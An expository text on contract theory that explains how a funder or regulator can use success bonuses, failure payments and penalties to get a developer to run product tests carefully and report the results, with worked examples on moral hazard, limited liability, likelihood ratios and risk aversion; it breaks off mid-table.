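# Paying Developers to Run and Report Risky Tests: Success Bonuses and Failure Penalties

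## What the principal wants to buy and what the developer can hide

Contract theory is the part of economics that studies how one party can get another to do something it would otherwise avoid, when the first party cannot see everything the second knows or does. In product testing, for example, a charity, employer or regulator may want a developer to run an expensive test that could ruin the product's prospects, but the developer may lose more from a bad result than from no result. Payments tied to the result then affect whether the developer runs a test, what kind it runs and whether it reports the result.

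The tuberculosis vaccine candidate M72/AS01E shows how much testing can cost. The Indian Express' *Gates MRI, SII tie-up for manufacture TB vaccine candidate* reports that it cut progression to active lung disease by about half in a trial with 3,575 participants. Despite this promising result, GSK, the company behind the vaccine, doubted that it would ever earn back the cost of the larger trials still needed and licensed it to the Gates Foundation in 2020, according to pharmaphorum's *Gates Foundation, Wellcome put $550m behind new TB jab*. Wellcome puts the cost of the Phase 3 trial, the large late trial that approval usually depends on, at about $550 million. Wellcome is paying up to $150 million of that, and the Gates Foundation is paying the rest. The trial has enrolled 20,000 people at 54 sites, was still running in July 2026, and may show that the vaccine does not work.

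There the funders pay a research institute that shares the foundation's name. A funder that pays an outside party has a harder time. Ridley, Sun and Xu (2025), in *Optimal Push, Pull, and Failure Funding for Global Health*, recall a malaria vaccine programme of the US Agency for International Development in which researchers diverted grant money and were indicted for theft and conspiracy. The problem also arises with smaller sums and no crime. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *False Positives and Innovation Incentives*, describe a software engineer who proposes a new feature. The company runs an A/B test, which compares users who have the feature with users who do not. If the numbers improve by a statistically significant margin, the company launches the feature, and the launch counts in the engineer's next performance review.

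In economics, the principal is the party that wants the information and sets the payments. Most of the literature calls the other party the agent, or the developer when the job is to test a product. A success is a result that is good for the product, and a failure is a result that is bad for it. A trial that uncovers a lethal side effect therefore ends in failure, even if it was well run and worth the money.

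### Three aims and four hidden things

The principal wants the developer to run a test that could change somebody's mind and to report the result, whatever it is. A developer can easily do only part of this. It can run a trial too small for any result to settle anything, or run an excellent trial and keep the result hidden.

Running a test properly takes effort, which the principal often cannot see. Ridley and colleagues note that a firm can shirk on a drug trial by assigning weaker staff, enrolling too few patients or skimping on follow-up, and then blame the poor infrastructure of the countries where trials of tropical medicines take place. Economists call this problem moral hazard, and it requires both a conflict of interest and an action that the principal cannot observe. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* illustrates this with insurance. People with full insurance may grow careless,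 but an insurer who could see every careless act could refuse to pay for it. In Ridley and colleagues' model, an honest trial costs the firm an amount c, while shirking costs only a fraction α of that and makes failure certain. Shirking is free when α is zero, and the temptation to shirk disappears when α is one because shirking then costs as much as an honest trial.

The developer may also know its own odds of success, or its own costs, better than the principal does, which is called adverse selection. In their survey *Algorithmic Contract Theory*, Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2024) distinguish moral hazard, where the developer's actions are hidden, from adverse selection, where its type (what it is or has) is hidden. For example, a drug firm has seen the earlier data and knows whether its candidate seems to have a 20% or a 60% chance of success. A firm with a weak drug may overstate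 its chances to win a grant and then barely try, while a firm with a strong one may understate them to qualify for support it does not need.

Private doubts can also stop a developer from proposing a test at all. Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich (2025), in *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice*, point out that a failed project goes on the adviser's record, while nobody observes the value lost when a project is never proposed. An adviser who shares all of the organisation's goals but dislikes looking incompetent will hold back projects the organisation would have wanted.

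Whether the principal learns anything from the test depends on its design. *Designing Incentives for Heterogeneous Researchers* (Yoder, 2022) gives the example of a vaccine maker that chooses the size of its trial, the control group (a placebo or an active treatment) and the main outcome to measure (any infection, or only severe disease). A principal can read a truthful report of the result and still not know the whole design. In another of Yoder's examples, a lawyer finds gross negligence in the first few documents and stops there. Her client learns that the evidence is strong, but can't tell how much longer she would have searched if those documents had shown nothing incriminating.

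Finally, the developer may be able to hide the result. If a result is verifiable, the principal can check it and write it into the contract. US law pushes drug trials in this direction by requiring firms to register them and report the results in a public database. In other settings, the principal may have only the developer's word, or the developer may be able to withhold a result but not forge it, as when academic researchers report selectively. Outsiders can read some results but not interpret them, such as the output of a credit-risk model whose workings are secret. Li (2026), in *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings*, studies a scientist who sees a promising microscope reading that only he can interpret. He will conceal the reading if he earns more by staying silent, and he may invent one if he earns more by reporting it.

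### The contract as a straight line

Suppose for now that there is one test, which ends in success or failure, and that both sides can verify the result. A contract on the result then sets two payments to the developer, s after a success and f after a failure. A positive f is a failure payment, and a negative f, which means the developer owes money, is a failure penalty. A success bonus is a payment the developer receives only after a success.

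This is the simplest affine contract. An affine contract pays a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to some measured result. If a success scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the payment is f + (s − f) × score. The difference s − f is the spread, which is how much more the contract pays the developer for a success than for a failure.

The developer has to decide before it knows the result, so it looks at the expected value: each payment multiplied by its probability, then added up. With p as the chance of success, this comes to

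ps + (1 − p)f = f + p(s − f).

The expected payment is a straight line in p that runs from f when success is impossible to s when it is certain, so its slope is the spread, s − f. Under a contract that pays $100 million for success and $20 million for failure, each additional percentage point of p adds $0.8 million to the expected payment. Ridley and colleagues cite approval rates for infectious-disease drugs of 23% at Phase II and 59% at Phase III. At those rates, the expected payment is 20 + 0.23 × 80 = $38.4 million for the Phase II drug and 20 + 0.59 × 80 = $67.2 million for the Phase III drug.

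Expected value alone determines a developer's choices only if the developer is risk-neutral, meaning it is indifferent between a sure $10 million and an even chance of $20 million or nothing. Liu and colleagues, Li, and Lukyanov and colleagues all assume risk neutrality. That assumption is reasonable for a large drug company but much less so for a start-up with one product and a year of cash.

If s and f are equal, the line is flat, and the developer collects the same fee for testing whatever happens. The fee can get a test run, but it gives the developer no reason to run the test well, since a developer that shirks is still paid and saves part of the cost. Any reason to try has to come from outside the contract, usually from the profit that an approved product would earn.

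The familiar ways of funding a test are all special cases, shown here with a payment of 20:

| Form | When money changes hands | s | f | Expected value to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | before the test | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Prize | after a success | 20 | 0 | 20p |
| Failure insurance | after a failure | 0 | 20 | 20(1 − p) |
| Fine | after a failure, from developer to principal | 0 | −20 | −20(1 − p) |

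Writers on health funding call grants "push" funding and prizes "pull" funding. The US National Institutes of Health mostly uses push funding. According to Li, an award generally fixes the sum for each year of a project at the outset, and yearly progress reports affect whether funding continues but not the amount. Kremer (2000), in *Creating Markets for New Vaccines Part I*, argues for pull funding in the later stages of vaccine research, because when the public pays only for a working vaccine, firms have a strong reason to pick projects with a reasonable chance of success. However, the firm must first find the money for the trial. Failure insurance refunds part of the testing cost after a bad result, but a firm still prefers to succeed if its product would earn more on the market than the refund. Fines are mainly a tool for regulators. Ridley and colleagues rule them out for global health,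 where money flows from funder to firm.

The table treats a grant as if s and f were both 20. That is right for incentives to do well, but a firm short of cash also cares when it is paid. Suppose it values a dollar paid after the trial at 60 cents today. A principal who promised 100 for success and 20 for failure can cut both payments by 20 and pay 12 at the start instead. The firm is as well off as before and its spread is still 80, but the principal saves 8. This is why Ridley and colleagues find that their funder never needs to pay for both success and failure in the same contract.

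Because expected pay is a straight line in p, the principal can also sort developers easily. A prize of 40 has an expected value of 40p, and a flat fee of 20 is worth 20 to everyone, so the two lines cross at p = 0.5. If the principal offers both as a menu, a set of contracts from which the developer picks one, developers with p above 0.5 will take the prize and those with p below 0.5 will take the fee.

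### What a result teaches

The line depends on the test only through p, which does not measure how much anyone learns.

Suppose that of every 100 products like this one, 40 are sound and 60 have a serious flaw. The prior, which is the chance that this one is sound before any test, is therefore 40%. The test passes 80% of sound products and 30% of flawed ones, so 32 sound and 18 flawed products pass. Of the 50 that pass, 32 are sound, so the chance of soundness after a pass is 64%. Of the 50 that fail, 8 are sound, so the chance after a failure is 16%. These two figures are the posteriors. They come from Bayes' rule, which divides the chance that the product is sound and gives this result by the total chance of this result.

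Half the products pass and half fail, so the average of the posteriors is 0.5 × 64% + 0.5 × 16% = 40%, the same as the prior. This holds for every test, because sorting the 40 sound products into passes and failures doesn't change how many there are. So no test can, on average, raise an informed person's confidence in the product. If confidence after a failure stays at 16%, a more convincing pass must also be rarer. A stricter test that leaves 88% confidence after a pass can pass only one product in three, because ⅓ × 88% + ⅔ × 16% = 40%.

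Economists often describe a test only by the posteriors it may produce and their probabilities. Like Yoder, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022) do this in *Buying Opinions*, and they let the developer choose any posteriors whose probability-weighted average equals the prior. The trial's size, control group and endpoint are not modeled separately.

Suppose the principal will release the product only if it is more likely than not to be sound. A pass on the test above raises the probability that it is sound from 40% to 64%, which changes the decision. A coin toss that passes half of all products, sound or flawed, would leave that probability at 40% whatever the result. A risky test is one with a substantial chance of failure. By that definition the coin toss is as risky as the real test, but it is worthless. An affine contract on the result has the same expected payment for both, f + 0.5(s − f).

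### What the payments can reach, and at what price

If the real test costs more than the coin toss, no choice of s and f will make the developer prefer the real test, so it is not implementable. A test or a way of working is implementable if some permitted contract makes it the developer's best choice. The definition is restricted to permitted contracts because there are limits on what a principal can charge.

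Dütting and colleagues illustrate the limit with a small example. A developer can do nothing, which yields nothing, work half-heartedly at a cost of 1, or work hard at a cost of 2. Half-hearted work yields a project worth 1 or 7 with equal chances, or 4 on average. Hard work yields 7 five times in six and 1 otherwise, or 6 on average. A principal that could charge any price could sell the project to the developer for 4, the most the work can yield on average after its cost. The developer would then keep whatever the project yields, work hard and break even on average. But one time in six, it would have paid 4 and spent 2 on a project worth 1.

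Many developers could not afford such a loss, and many principals could not collect it. The liability floor is the most the contract can make the developer lose. If it is zero, the principal can pay the developer but never charge them. In the software model of Liu and colleagues, the engineer gets a launch bonus plus a share of the feature's long-run value, with a cap on what the company can claw back. Suppose the bonus is $10,000, the share is 1% and the cap is $5,000. If the feature loses the company $2 million, the engineer's share of the loss is $20,000, but the company can take back only $5,000, so the engineer still gains $5,000 from a harmful launch.

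In the example of Dütting and colleagues, hard work raises the chance of the good result by a third and costs the developer 1 more, so the good result must pay at least 3 more than the middling one to make hard work worthwhile. With a floor of zero on payments, the cheapest such contract pays 3 for the good result and nothing for the middling one. The developer then expects to receive 2.5 for work that costs 2. The extra 0.5 is rent, the expected payment beyond the cost of the work. The contract is also a corner solution, meaning that one of its payments is at its limit. The principal would pay less than zero for the middling result if the floor allowed it.

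Meeting the floor often requires paying the developer a rent. A contract of s = 80 and f = −20 breaches a floor of zero, but s = 100 and f = 0 has the same spread and costs the principal 20 more in every case. *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States* (2025) uses this reasoning to set the floor aside in its analysis of which tests are implementable, because a large enough constant bonus satisfies the floor without changing the incentives. This works when the principal knows the developer's situation, but if the principal is also guessing at the odds, a more generous contract may attract developers who should not be testing at all.

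### The order of the work

It makes sense to start with one known test and a developer whose costs and odds the principal knows, and to find the lowest payments that cover those costs and make honest work worthwhile. The principal can then decide which outcome to attach the money to, depending on how rare success and failure are. The next step is to make sure the payments still work when the developer can choose a less informative test with the same chance of success, and then when it can misreport a result that the principal cannot check at once, or hide a bad one. Private knowledge of the odds comes after this, because a single offer must then serve developers with different prospects. Products that pass by luck complicate the offer further, as does a series of tests, since each result changes what the next test is worth. Evidence on how people behave under such payments comes last, because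 it bears on every earlier choice.

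## Calculating the payments for one known test

Suppose the principal has already chosen the test. The developer can work carefully, which costs c and succeeds with probability p, or carelessly, which costs nothing and succeeds with a lower probability q. It can also refuse the contract and get zero. Everyone can see the result, but the principal can't see how carefully the developer worked. Laffont and Martimort (2001) use this case, with two levels of effort and two results, to introduce moral hazard in *The Theory of Incentives I*. The running example has c = 1, p = 0.4 and q = 0.1, with money in millions of dollars.

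*Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* (2020) represents these chances with three kinds of task. An impossible task fails however hard anyone works, a trivial one succeeds without work, and a moderate one succeeds only with work. In the running example, 60 tasks in 100 are impossible, 10 are trivial and 30 are moderate, so careful work changes the result only 30 times in 100. Neither side knows which kind this task is.

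### Getting the developer to accept and to work

If the principal could watch the work, it would pay 1 for careful work whatever the result, and nothing for careless work. Since it can't, it has to make careful work the developer's own best choice. Careful work brings the developer ps + (1 − p)f − c on average, and careless work brings qs + (1 − q)f. The developer chooses careful work if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to the effort condition:

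(p − q)(s − f) ≥ c.

Models of this kind usually assume that an indifferent developer does what the principal wants. In the example, the spread s − f must be at least 1/0.3 = 3.33. This is more than three times the cost of the work because the developer bears that cost every time, but the work makes a difference only three times in ten. The condition puts no limit on s or f separately.

The developer must also prefer careful work to refusing, which gives the participation condition:

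ps + (1 − p)f ≥ c.

Neither payment can be below −L, where L is the most the principal can charge the developer. The developer also bears the cost of the work, c, so a failure can leave it worse off by L + c.

### The cheapest contract

The principal wants the smallest expected payment, ps + (1 − p)f, that meets all these conditions. This is a linear program because the expected payment and the conditions are all linear in s and f.

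Each contract can be plotted as a point on a chart with f on the horizontal axis and s on the vertical axis. The effort condition allows the points on or above a rising line, s = f + 3.33. The participation condition allows the points on or above a falling line, because a developer who gets less for failure needs more for success. In the example, lowering f by 1 raises the s required on this line by 1.5, because failure is 1.5 times as likely as success. The floor on f removes every point to the left of f = −L. The floor on s never matters, because s has to be higher than f. The remaining region has no upper limit, and the principal looks for the cheapest point in it.

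The rising and falling lines cross at

f = −qc/(p − q) and s = (1 − q)c/(p − q),

which in the example means f = −0.33 and s = 3. If L is smaller than qc/(p − q), the principal can't charge enough to reach that crossing. The best contract then lies at the corner where the floor meets the rising line:

f = −L and s = f + c/(p − q).

The same result follows without the chart. The expected payment is f + p(s − f). Since f can't be below −L and the spread s − f can't be below c/(p − q), any contract that gets careful work costs at least −L + pc/(p − q), and the corner contract costs exactly that. Subtracting the cost of the work, c, leaves the developer a rent of qc/(p − q) − L.

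With no penalties, L is zero and the rent is qc/(p − q). The principal pays 3.33 for success and nothing for failure. This averages 1.33 for work that costs 1, so the rent is 0.33. If the principal could charge up to 0.1 for failure, it would charge the full 0.1 and pay 3.23 for success, and the rent would fall to 0.23.

Dütting and colleagues write the problem as a linear program for any number of actions and results, with no payment below zero. They note that at least one optimal contract has fewer non-zero payments than the developer has actions, so one payment is enough when the only choices are careful and careless work. Every linear program also has a dual, a companion program whose solution gives the rate at which the optimal value changes as each condition is tightened. For the effort condition, this rate is p/(p − q) = 1.33, so each extra dollar that careless work saves the developer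 adds $1.33 to the principal's expected payment.

Once L reaches 0.33, the developer earns no rent and the principal pays 1 on average, which is the cost of the work. If L is above 0.33, many contracts have this same average payment. With L = 1, for example, the principal can offer s = 3 and f = −0.33, s = 4 and f = −1, or any weighted average of the two. Under the first, careful work, careless work and refusal are all worth zero to the developer, so a small error in the principal's estimate of q could lead the developer to choose careless work. Under the second, careless work loses the developer 0.5 on average. Selling the project to the developer is another such contract if the floor is low enough. If success is worth 10 to the principal and failure nothing, a price of 3 gives s = 7 and f = −3, which also averages 1.

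### Where the rent comes from and what it changes

With a floor of zero, the developer can always take the contract and do nothing. One task in ten is trivial and succeeds anyway, so doing nothing earns 0.1 × 3.33 = 0.33 on average. Careful work must therefore leave the developer at least 0.33, which is the entire rent.

The principal can reduce the rent by making it harder for careless work to pass. If a stricter protocol halves q to 0.05 and leaves p unchanged, the success payment falls to 2.86 and the rent to 0.14. *Information Design in the Principal-Agent Problem* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2022) studies a planner who decides what the principal gets to see. Careful work always produces a high signal, and careless work produces one with a probability the planner chooses. The best contract pays only on the high signal, and the payment equals the extra cost of careful work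 divided by the difference between the two probabilities of a high signal. If careful work costs 1 more, the payment is 1.11 when careless work produces a high signal 10% of the time and 2 when it does so half the time. The developer works equally hard in both cases, so the extra 0.89 is all rent.

The rent also affects which tests the principal is willing to buy. Suppose a success is worth B to the principal and a failure is worth nothing. Careful work is worth its cost if 0.3B is at least 1, which means B is at least 3.33. But with a floor of zero, the principal has to pay 1.33 for careful work, so it buys it only if B is at least 4.44. At B = 4.4, the principal does slightly better by offering nothing and accepting the result of careless work. The two sides together then gain 0.44, instead of the 0.76 they would have gained from careful work.

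Balmaceda, Balceiro and Correa derive a limit on this loss in *The cost of moral hazard and limited liability in the principal-agent problem*. Under the standard assumption that better results are stronger evidence of effort, the best possible combined gain is at most the actual gain multiplied by the number of effort levels. The limit here is a factor of two, and the example comes fairly close at 1.73. A principal that also learns from a failure would value the careful test differently but would still have to pay 1.33 for it.

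### A penalty is a bonus with a lower base

If we take 0.33 off both payments in the contract that pays 3.33 for success and nothing for failure, the developer gets 3 for success and owes 0.33 for failure. The difference between the payments is still 3.33, so the developer has the same incentive to work, but the base payment and the developer's rent are lower.

This is the main lesson of the simple model. For a risk-neutral developer, a penalty is a bonus with a lower base, because only the spread affects effort. The principal can even describe one contract in several ways:

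| Description | Fixed payment | Added on success | Added on failure | s | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry charge and bonus | −0.33 | 3.33 | 0 | 3 | −0.33 |
| Bonus and penalty | 0 | 3 | −0.33 | 3 | −0.33 |
| Fee and penalty | 3 | 0 | −3.33 | 3 | −0.33 |

The penalty in the last row is ten times the one in the row above, but the developer ends up with the same money in every case. Real people may still react to the wording, which this model leaves out.

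In standard models without a floor, the agent's rent must be zero because the principal can lower the base. *Providing Certainty* (2026) gives an exception in which the agent decides when to invest and the principal influences that decision through a policy it sets over time. In this case, the agent can earn a rent even when no floor binds.

*Moral Hazard in LTI Dynamics* (Jeong, Su and colleagues, 2026) derives the same two kinds of contract for a control engineering problem. The agent chooses between an easier and a more demanding way of controlling a system, such as the frequency of a power grid or a person's body weight, and the principal sees only noisy measurements. The principal pays one amount if the measurements suggest the agent chose the more demanding way, and a lower amount otherwise. The lower payment is generally a fine when there is no minimum payment. If payments can't be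 negative, it is zero, and the agent strictly prefers the contract to refusing it. The agent is risk-averse, so the fine doesn't depend on risk neutrality.

### What breaks the equivalence

The argument assumes that the principal is free to lower the base, which is often not the case. The classic treatment is Sappington (1983), *Limited liability contracts between principal and agent*. The discussion-paper version, *Limited Liability Contracts*, gives bankruptcy clauses and the limited liability of shareholders as everyday examples of a floor. The developer can get around the floor by posting a bond when it signs. In the running example, it would hand over 0.33 at the start and receive 3.33 if the test succeeds, so nobody would have to collect money from it after a failure. But as Sappington notes, a bond doesn't help if the developer lacks the cash. He also finds that, other things equal,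 the principal prefers the agent who can bear the largest loss. In the running example, every extra dollar the developer can lose saves the principal a dollar of rent, until no rent is left.

Unlike the developer here, Sappington's agent learns how hard the task is after signing but before choosing its effort. The principal can therefore also save money by asking for less than the efficient output when the task is hard. In his worked example, the task is equally likely to be easy or hard, and the efficient outputs are 2 and 0.5. An agent with an easy task can pretend that it is hard and produce only 0.5, so the principal has to pay 1.19 for the output of 2 to prevent this. If the principal asks for only 0.29 when the task is hard, the agent gains less by pretending, and a payment of 1.06 for the output of 2 is enough. The principal loses some worthwhile output when the task is hard but saves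 more than that when it is easy. If the floor is low enough, the principal has no reason to do this and asks for the efficient amounts.

Innes (1990), in *Limited liability and incentive contracting with ex-ante action choices*, applied the same idea to finance. If both sides are risk-neutral and the investor's payment can't fall as earnings rise, the best contract is ordinary debt. The entrepreneur gets nothing when earnings are too low to repay the loan and otherwise keeps what is left after repayment. As with the success bonus, bad results pay the minimum and good results reward effort. Poblete and Spulber (2011), in *The Form of Incentive Contracts*, gave a more general rule for a risk-neutral agent with limited liability. Under this rule, the contract provides incentives in the states of the world where they return more than they cost.

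Risk aversion breaks the equivalence even when there is no floor. A risk-averse developer gets less satisfaction from each extra dollar the more dollars it has. Laffont and Martimort work out a case in which giving the developer u units of satisfaction takes u + ru²/2 dollars, where a higher r means greater risk aversion. Suppose r = 0.3 and careful work reduces the developer's satisfaction by one unit. If the principal could see the work, a fixed fee of $1.15 would be enough. If it can't, the cheapest contract pays $4.35 for success and charges $0.32 for failure, an average of $1.55.

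The difference of 0.4 is about as large as the rent of 0.33 in the running example, but the developer is no better off for it, since the money only makes up for the risk. In this model the extra cost is

rc²p(1 − p) / 2(p − q)²,

so doubling the cost of careful work makes it four times as large. It also rises steeply as p and q get closer together, because the principal then needs a much wider spread to get any effort.

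For such a developer, the effect of a spread also depends on where it sits. With r = 0.3, the spread from 0 to 3.33 is worth 2.44 units of satisfaction, while the same spread from −0.33 to 3 is worth 2.60. A penalty therefore motivates slightly more than a bonus of the same size, but it also makes the developer harder to persuade to sign.

The equivalence also assumes that the developer can't stay silent. A developer that can hide a failed test will never pay a penalty for it, so f effectively can't be lower than what the developer gets for reporting nothing.

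### What a payment for failure does

A principal might want to soften the blow of a bad result by paying for failure. The cost of doing so is clearest if careless work always fails, as Ridley and colleagues assume. Then q is zero and the effort condition becomes

s ≥ f + c/p.

A careless developer collects f every time, so each unit the principal pays for failure raises the required success payment by one unit. With c = 1 and p = 0.4, the principal can pay 2.5 for success and nothing for failure. The average payment is then 1, which leaves the developer no rent even without a penalty. If the principal pays 0.5 for failure, it must pay 3 for success. The average payment rises to 1.5, and the developer keeps the extra 0.5 as rent.

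If careless work costs a fraction α of what careful work costs, as in Ridley and colleagues, the developer saves only (1 − α)c by being careless, and the required spread shrinks to (1 − α)c/p. At α = 0.6, a spread of 1 is enough.

However, the developer may also have its own reasons to want a success, and these count towards the spread it needs. Suppose q is again 0.1, a success would earn the developer 1 on the market, and a public failure would cost it 3 in lost business. The developer is then 4 better off succeeding than failing, even without payment from the principal. This is more than the 3.33 needed to make careful work worthwhile, so if the developer agrees to run the test, it will run it carefully.

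The difficulty is getting the developer to agree to the test. On average, running it brings the developer 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4 from these outside effects, and the work costs 1, so the developer will refuse unless the principal pays at least 2.4 on average. The principal could pay a flat fee of 2.4. It could also pay 2 for success and 2.67 for failure, because the developer has 0.67 more incentive to succeed than it needs. If the principal added a penalty for failure, it would have to pay more for success and would gain nothing. A payment for failure can therefore be part of the cheapest contract when the developer loses more from a bad result than from no result.

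### Recognising a wrong spread

The principal has only estimates of c, p and q, so it will sometimes get the payments wrong. The table shows the developer's expected payoff after costs under several contracts, using the running example without outside effects.

| s | f | Careful work | Careless work | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 | accepts and works carefully |
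| 2 | 0 | −0.20 | 0.20 | accepts and works carelessly |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | accepts and works carelessly |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.10 | −0.15 | refuses |

The refused contract's spread of 3.5 is wide enough, but its base is too low. The principal could fix it by adding 0.2 to both payments. Raising both payments by the same amount would not fix the contracts that lead to careless work, because their spreads are too narrow.

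If the principal never charges for failure, careless work can't lose the developer money, so the developer has no reason to refuse even a badly designed contract. A high acceptance rate is therefore no evidence that the payments are right, and the principal has to look at the test results. In 20 tests, it should see about eight successes if developers are careful and about two if they are careless. A single failure is weak evidence of carelessness, raising its probability only from 50% to 60% if the principal initially thought careful and careless work equally likely.

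A principal that is unsure about q can widen the spread as a precaution. If careless work succeeds 20% of the time, the required spread is 5, and a developer paid 3.33 for success earns twice as much by being careless. Paying 5 for success gets careful work whether q is 0.1 or 0.2, but it raises the average payment from 1.33 to 2 and the developer's rent from 0.33 to 1.

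## Choosing which outcome carries the money: rare successes and rare failures

In the running example, careful work succeeds four times in ten, so neither success nor failure would be surprising. Many tests have more predictable results. A long-shot drug candidate will probably fail however well the firm runs the trial, while a routine safety check on a mature product will probably pass. The principal then has to think harder about which result to tie the money to.

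Rewarding a good result or punishing a bad one is a useful incentive only if that result is much more likely under one way of working than under the other. If most careless developers succeed anyway, a success bonus does little to reward care.

### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a result is its probability under careful work divided by its probability under careless work. For success this is p/q, which is 4 in the running example, and for failure it is (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is 0.67. Holmström (2016), in his Nobel lecture *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, explains that a ratio above 1 is evidence of high effort and calls for a bonus, while a ratio below 1 calls for a punishment. The stronger the evidence, the larger the bonus or punishment should be. He finds this surprising because the principal designed the contract to make the developer work carefully, and so already knows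 that the developer did.

The ratio matters because it determines how much a careless developer can collect. Dividing the top and bottom of the earlier rent formula by q gives

rent = c / (p/q − 1).

The rent is a third of the cost of the work at a ratio of 4, equal to the cost at a ratio of 2, and ten times the cost at a ratio of 1.1. As before, a risk-neutral developer who can pay a penalty of this size earns no rent at any ratio.

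### Two lopsided tests

The table compares a test that rarely succeeds with one that rarely fails. Careful work costs 1 in both.

| | Rare success | Rare failure |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, careful work (p) | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Chance of success, careless work (q) | 0.001 | 0.80 |
| Likelihood ratio of success | 50 | 1.19 |
| Likelihood ratio of failure | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| Success bonus if f can't be below zero | 20.4 | 6.67 |
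| Average payment under that bonus | 1.02 | 6.33 |
| Rent under that bonus | 0.02 | 5.33 |
| Payments that leave no rent | s = 20.39, f = −0.02 | s = 1.33, f = −5.33 |

In the first case, a success is strong evidence of careful work. If the principal initially thinks careful and careless work are equally likely, a success raises the chance of careful work from 50% to 98%, while a failure raises the chance of careless work only to 51%. The bonus is large but very hard to earn without careful work, so the developer keeps almost no rent, and a penalty could save the principal only 0.02.

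In the second case, careless work passes eight times in ten, so a careless developer earns 5.33 on average from a bonus of 6.67. This is why the rent is so large. Laffont and Martimort note that economists often call such a bonus an efficiency wage. It resembles a wage here because a careful developer collects it 19 times in 20 and works to avoid losing it.

Failure is the informative result here because it is four times as likely after careless work as after careful work. If the developer can pay a penalty of 5.33 for failure, the principal needs to pay only 1.33 for success. The average payment is then 0.95 × 1.33 − 0.05 × 5.33 = 1, which equals the cost of the work, so the rent disappears. But a developer who works carefully and still fails loses 6.33, including the cost of the work.

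If the developer can't pay any penalty, the principal may choose not to pay for careful work even when it is worth its cost. Careful work prevents 15 failures in 100, so it is worth its cost if avoiding a failure is worth at least 6.67. But the principal has to pay the developer 6.33 on average to get careful work, so it gains only if avoiding a failure is worth at least 42.2 to it. In the rare-success case, the two thresholds are almost the same, at 20.4 and 20.8.

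The rare-failure bonus is also more sensitive to errors in estimating q, the probability of success under careless work. If q is 0.85 instead of 0.80, the bonus rises from 6.67 to 10 and the rent from 5.33 to 8.5. In the rare-success case, doubling q from 0.001 to 0.002 raises the bonus only from 20.4 to 20.8.

### When the best result should earn nothing

The same reasoning can give odd answers when a test has more than two results. Suppose a trial can end in a poor, solid or spectacular result. Careful work produces these results 30%, 60% and 10% of the time, and careless work 71%, 20% and 9% of the time. Careful work makes a solid result three times as likely (a likelihood ratio of 3) but barely changes the chance of a spectacular one (a ratio of 1.1), which is mostly luck.

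If payments cannot fall below zero, the cheapest contract pays 2.5 for a solid result and nothing for the other two, which leaves the agent a rent of 0.5. Paying only for a spectacular result would require a prize of 100 and leave a rent of 9. Holmström describes a similar case in which a very good result is mainly a sign that times were good and, given good times, may suggest that the agent slacked.

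A developer with a spectacular result would want to spoil it so that it looks only solid. If the developer can do this, the payment must never fall as the result improves, as in Innes's debt contract. The principal then pays 2.44 for either a solid or a spectacular result, and its average payment rises from 1.5 to 1.71.

Poblete and Spulber find that, for a risk-neutral developer with limited liability, debt is the best contract if incentives return more in better states of the world, and a capped bonus is best if they return more in worse states.

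### Developers who dislike risk

For a risk-averse developer, the likelihood ratio matters even without a floor. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, derived the condition that the best contract must satisfy. With only careful and careless work to choose from, the payment t for each result satisfies

1/u′(t) = λ + μ(1 − 1/likelihood ratio).

Here u′(t) is the satisfaction the developer would gain from one dollar on top of t, so the left side is the dollar cost of giving the developer a little more satisfaction. The number λ measures how much the participation condition costs the principal, and μ does the same for the effort condition.

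In the earlier example with r = 0.3, λ = 1.3 and μ = 0.8, the contract pays $4.35 for success and charges $0.32 for failure. The right side is 1.3 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1.9 for success and 1.3 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.9 for failure. If the principal could see the work, μ would be zero, both sides would equal 1.3 for either result, and the developer would get the flat fee of $1.15.

Holmstrom also interprets the condition as a trade-off between better incentives and the burden on the developer. Changing the payment for a result improves incentives more if effort strongly affects that result, and it burdens the developer more if the result is common. A bonus or penalty therefore works well when it is attached to a rare result that depends heavily on effort.

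With milder risk aversion, at r = 0.1, careful work would cost the principal 1.05 if the principal could observe it. Otherwise, the rare-failure test costs 1.16 on average, with a payment of 1.42 for success and a penalty of 3.91 for failure. The rare-success test costs 2.04 on average and needs a prize of 41.2. It costs so much more because careful work changes its result only 49 times in 1,000, compared with 150 for the rare-failure test.

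The principal can reduce the burden of risk by collecting more evidence. Holmstrom shows that any additional information about effort, however noisy, is valuable if it is free. Collecting it only after a bad result may be cheapest. Suppose an investigation after a failure finds a serious lapse in 80% of careless tests and 10% of careful ones. In the rare-failure case, the principal can then charge the developer 3.95 if it finds a lapse and pay 1.09 otherwise. The average payment falls from 1.16 to 1.06, before the cost of investigating, because a careful developer now pays the penalty once in 200 tests instead of once in 20.

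The investigation doesn't help if the floor is zero. The developer already gets nothing after a failure, so the principal has nothing left to take away when it finds a lapse, and the rent stays at 5.33.

Holmstrom finds that a risk-neutral insurer should charge a fixed deductible if precautions affect the chance of an accident but not the amount of damage, because the amount of damage is then no evidence of carelessness. Likewise, a penalty for a failed test should grow with the harm only if carelessness makes the harm worse.

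According to *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, the original result assumes that the principal needs to consider only small changes in effort. But a developer may be more tempted to abandon the work than to reduce effort slightly, so the principal should also calculate the ratio for abandoning it.

### A huge penalty for a very rare result

If it makes sense to penalize a rare, informative result, the principal could attach an even larger penalty to an even rarer result. Mirrlees (1999), in *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour*, showed that under certain conditions such contracts can do almost as well as if the principal could watch the work.

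Suppose the test score is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and averages 1 after careful work and 0 after careless work. The developer gets a flat fee but pays a penalty if the score is below a cutoff. The penalties that follow are measured by the satisfaction the developer loses, in multiples of the satisfaction lost by working carefully.

| Cutoff | Chance of penalty, careful work | Chance of penalty, careless work | Penalty needed | Average penalty, careful work |
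|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 7.4 | 0.17 |
| −2 | 0.13% | 2.3% | 47 | 0.06 |
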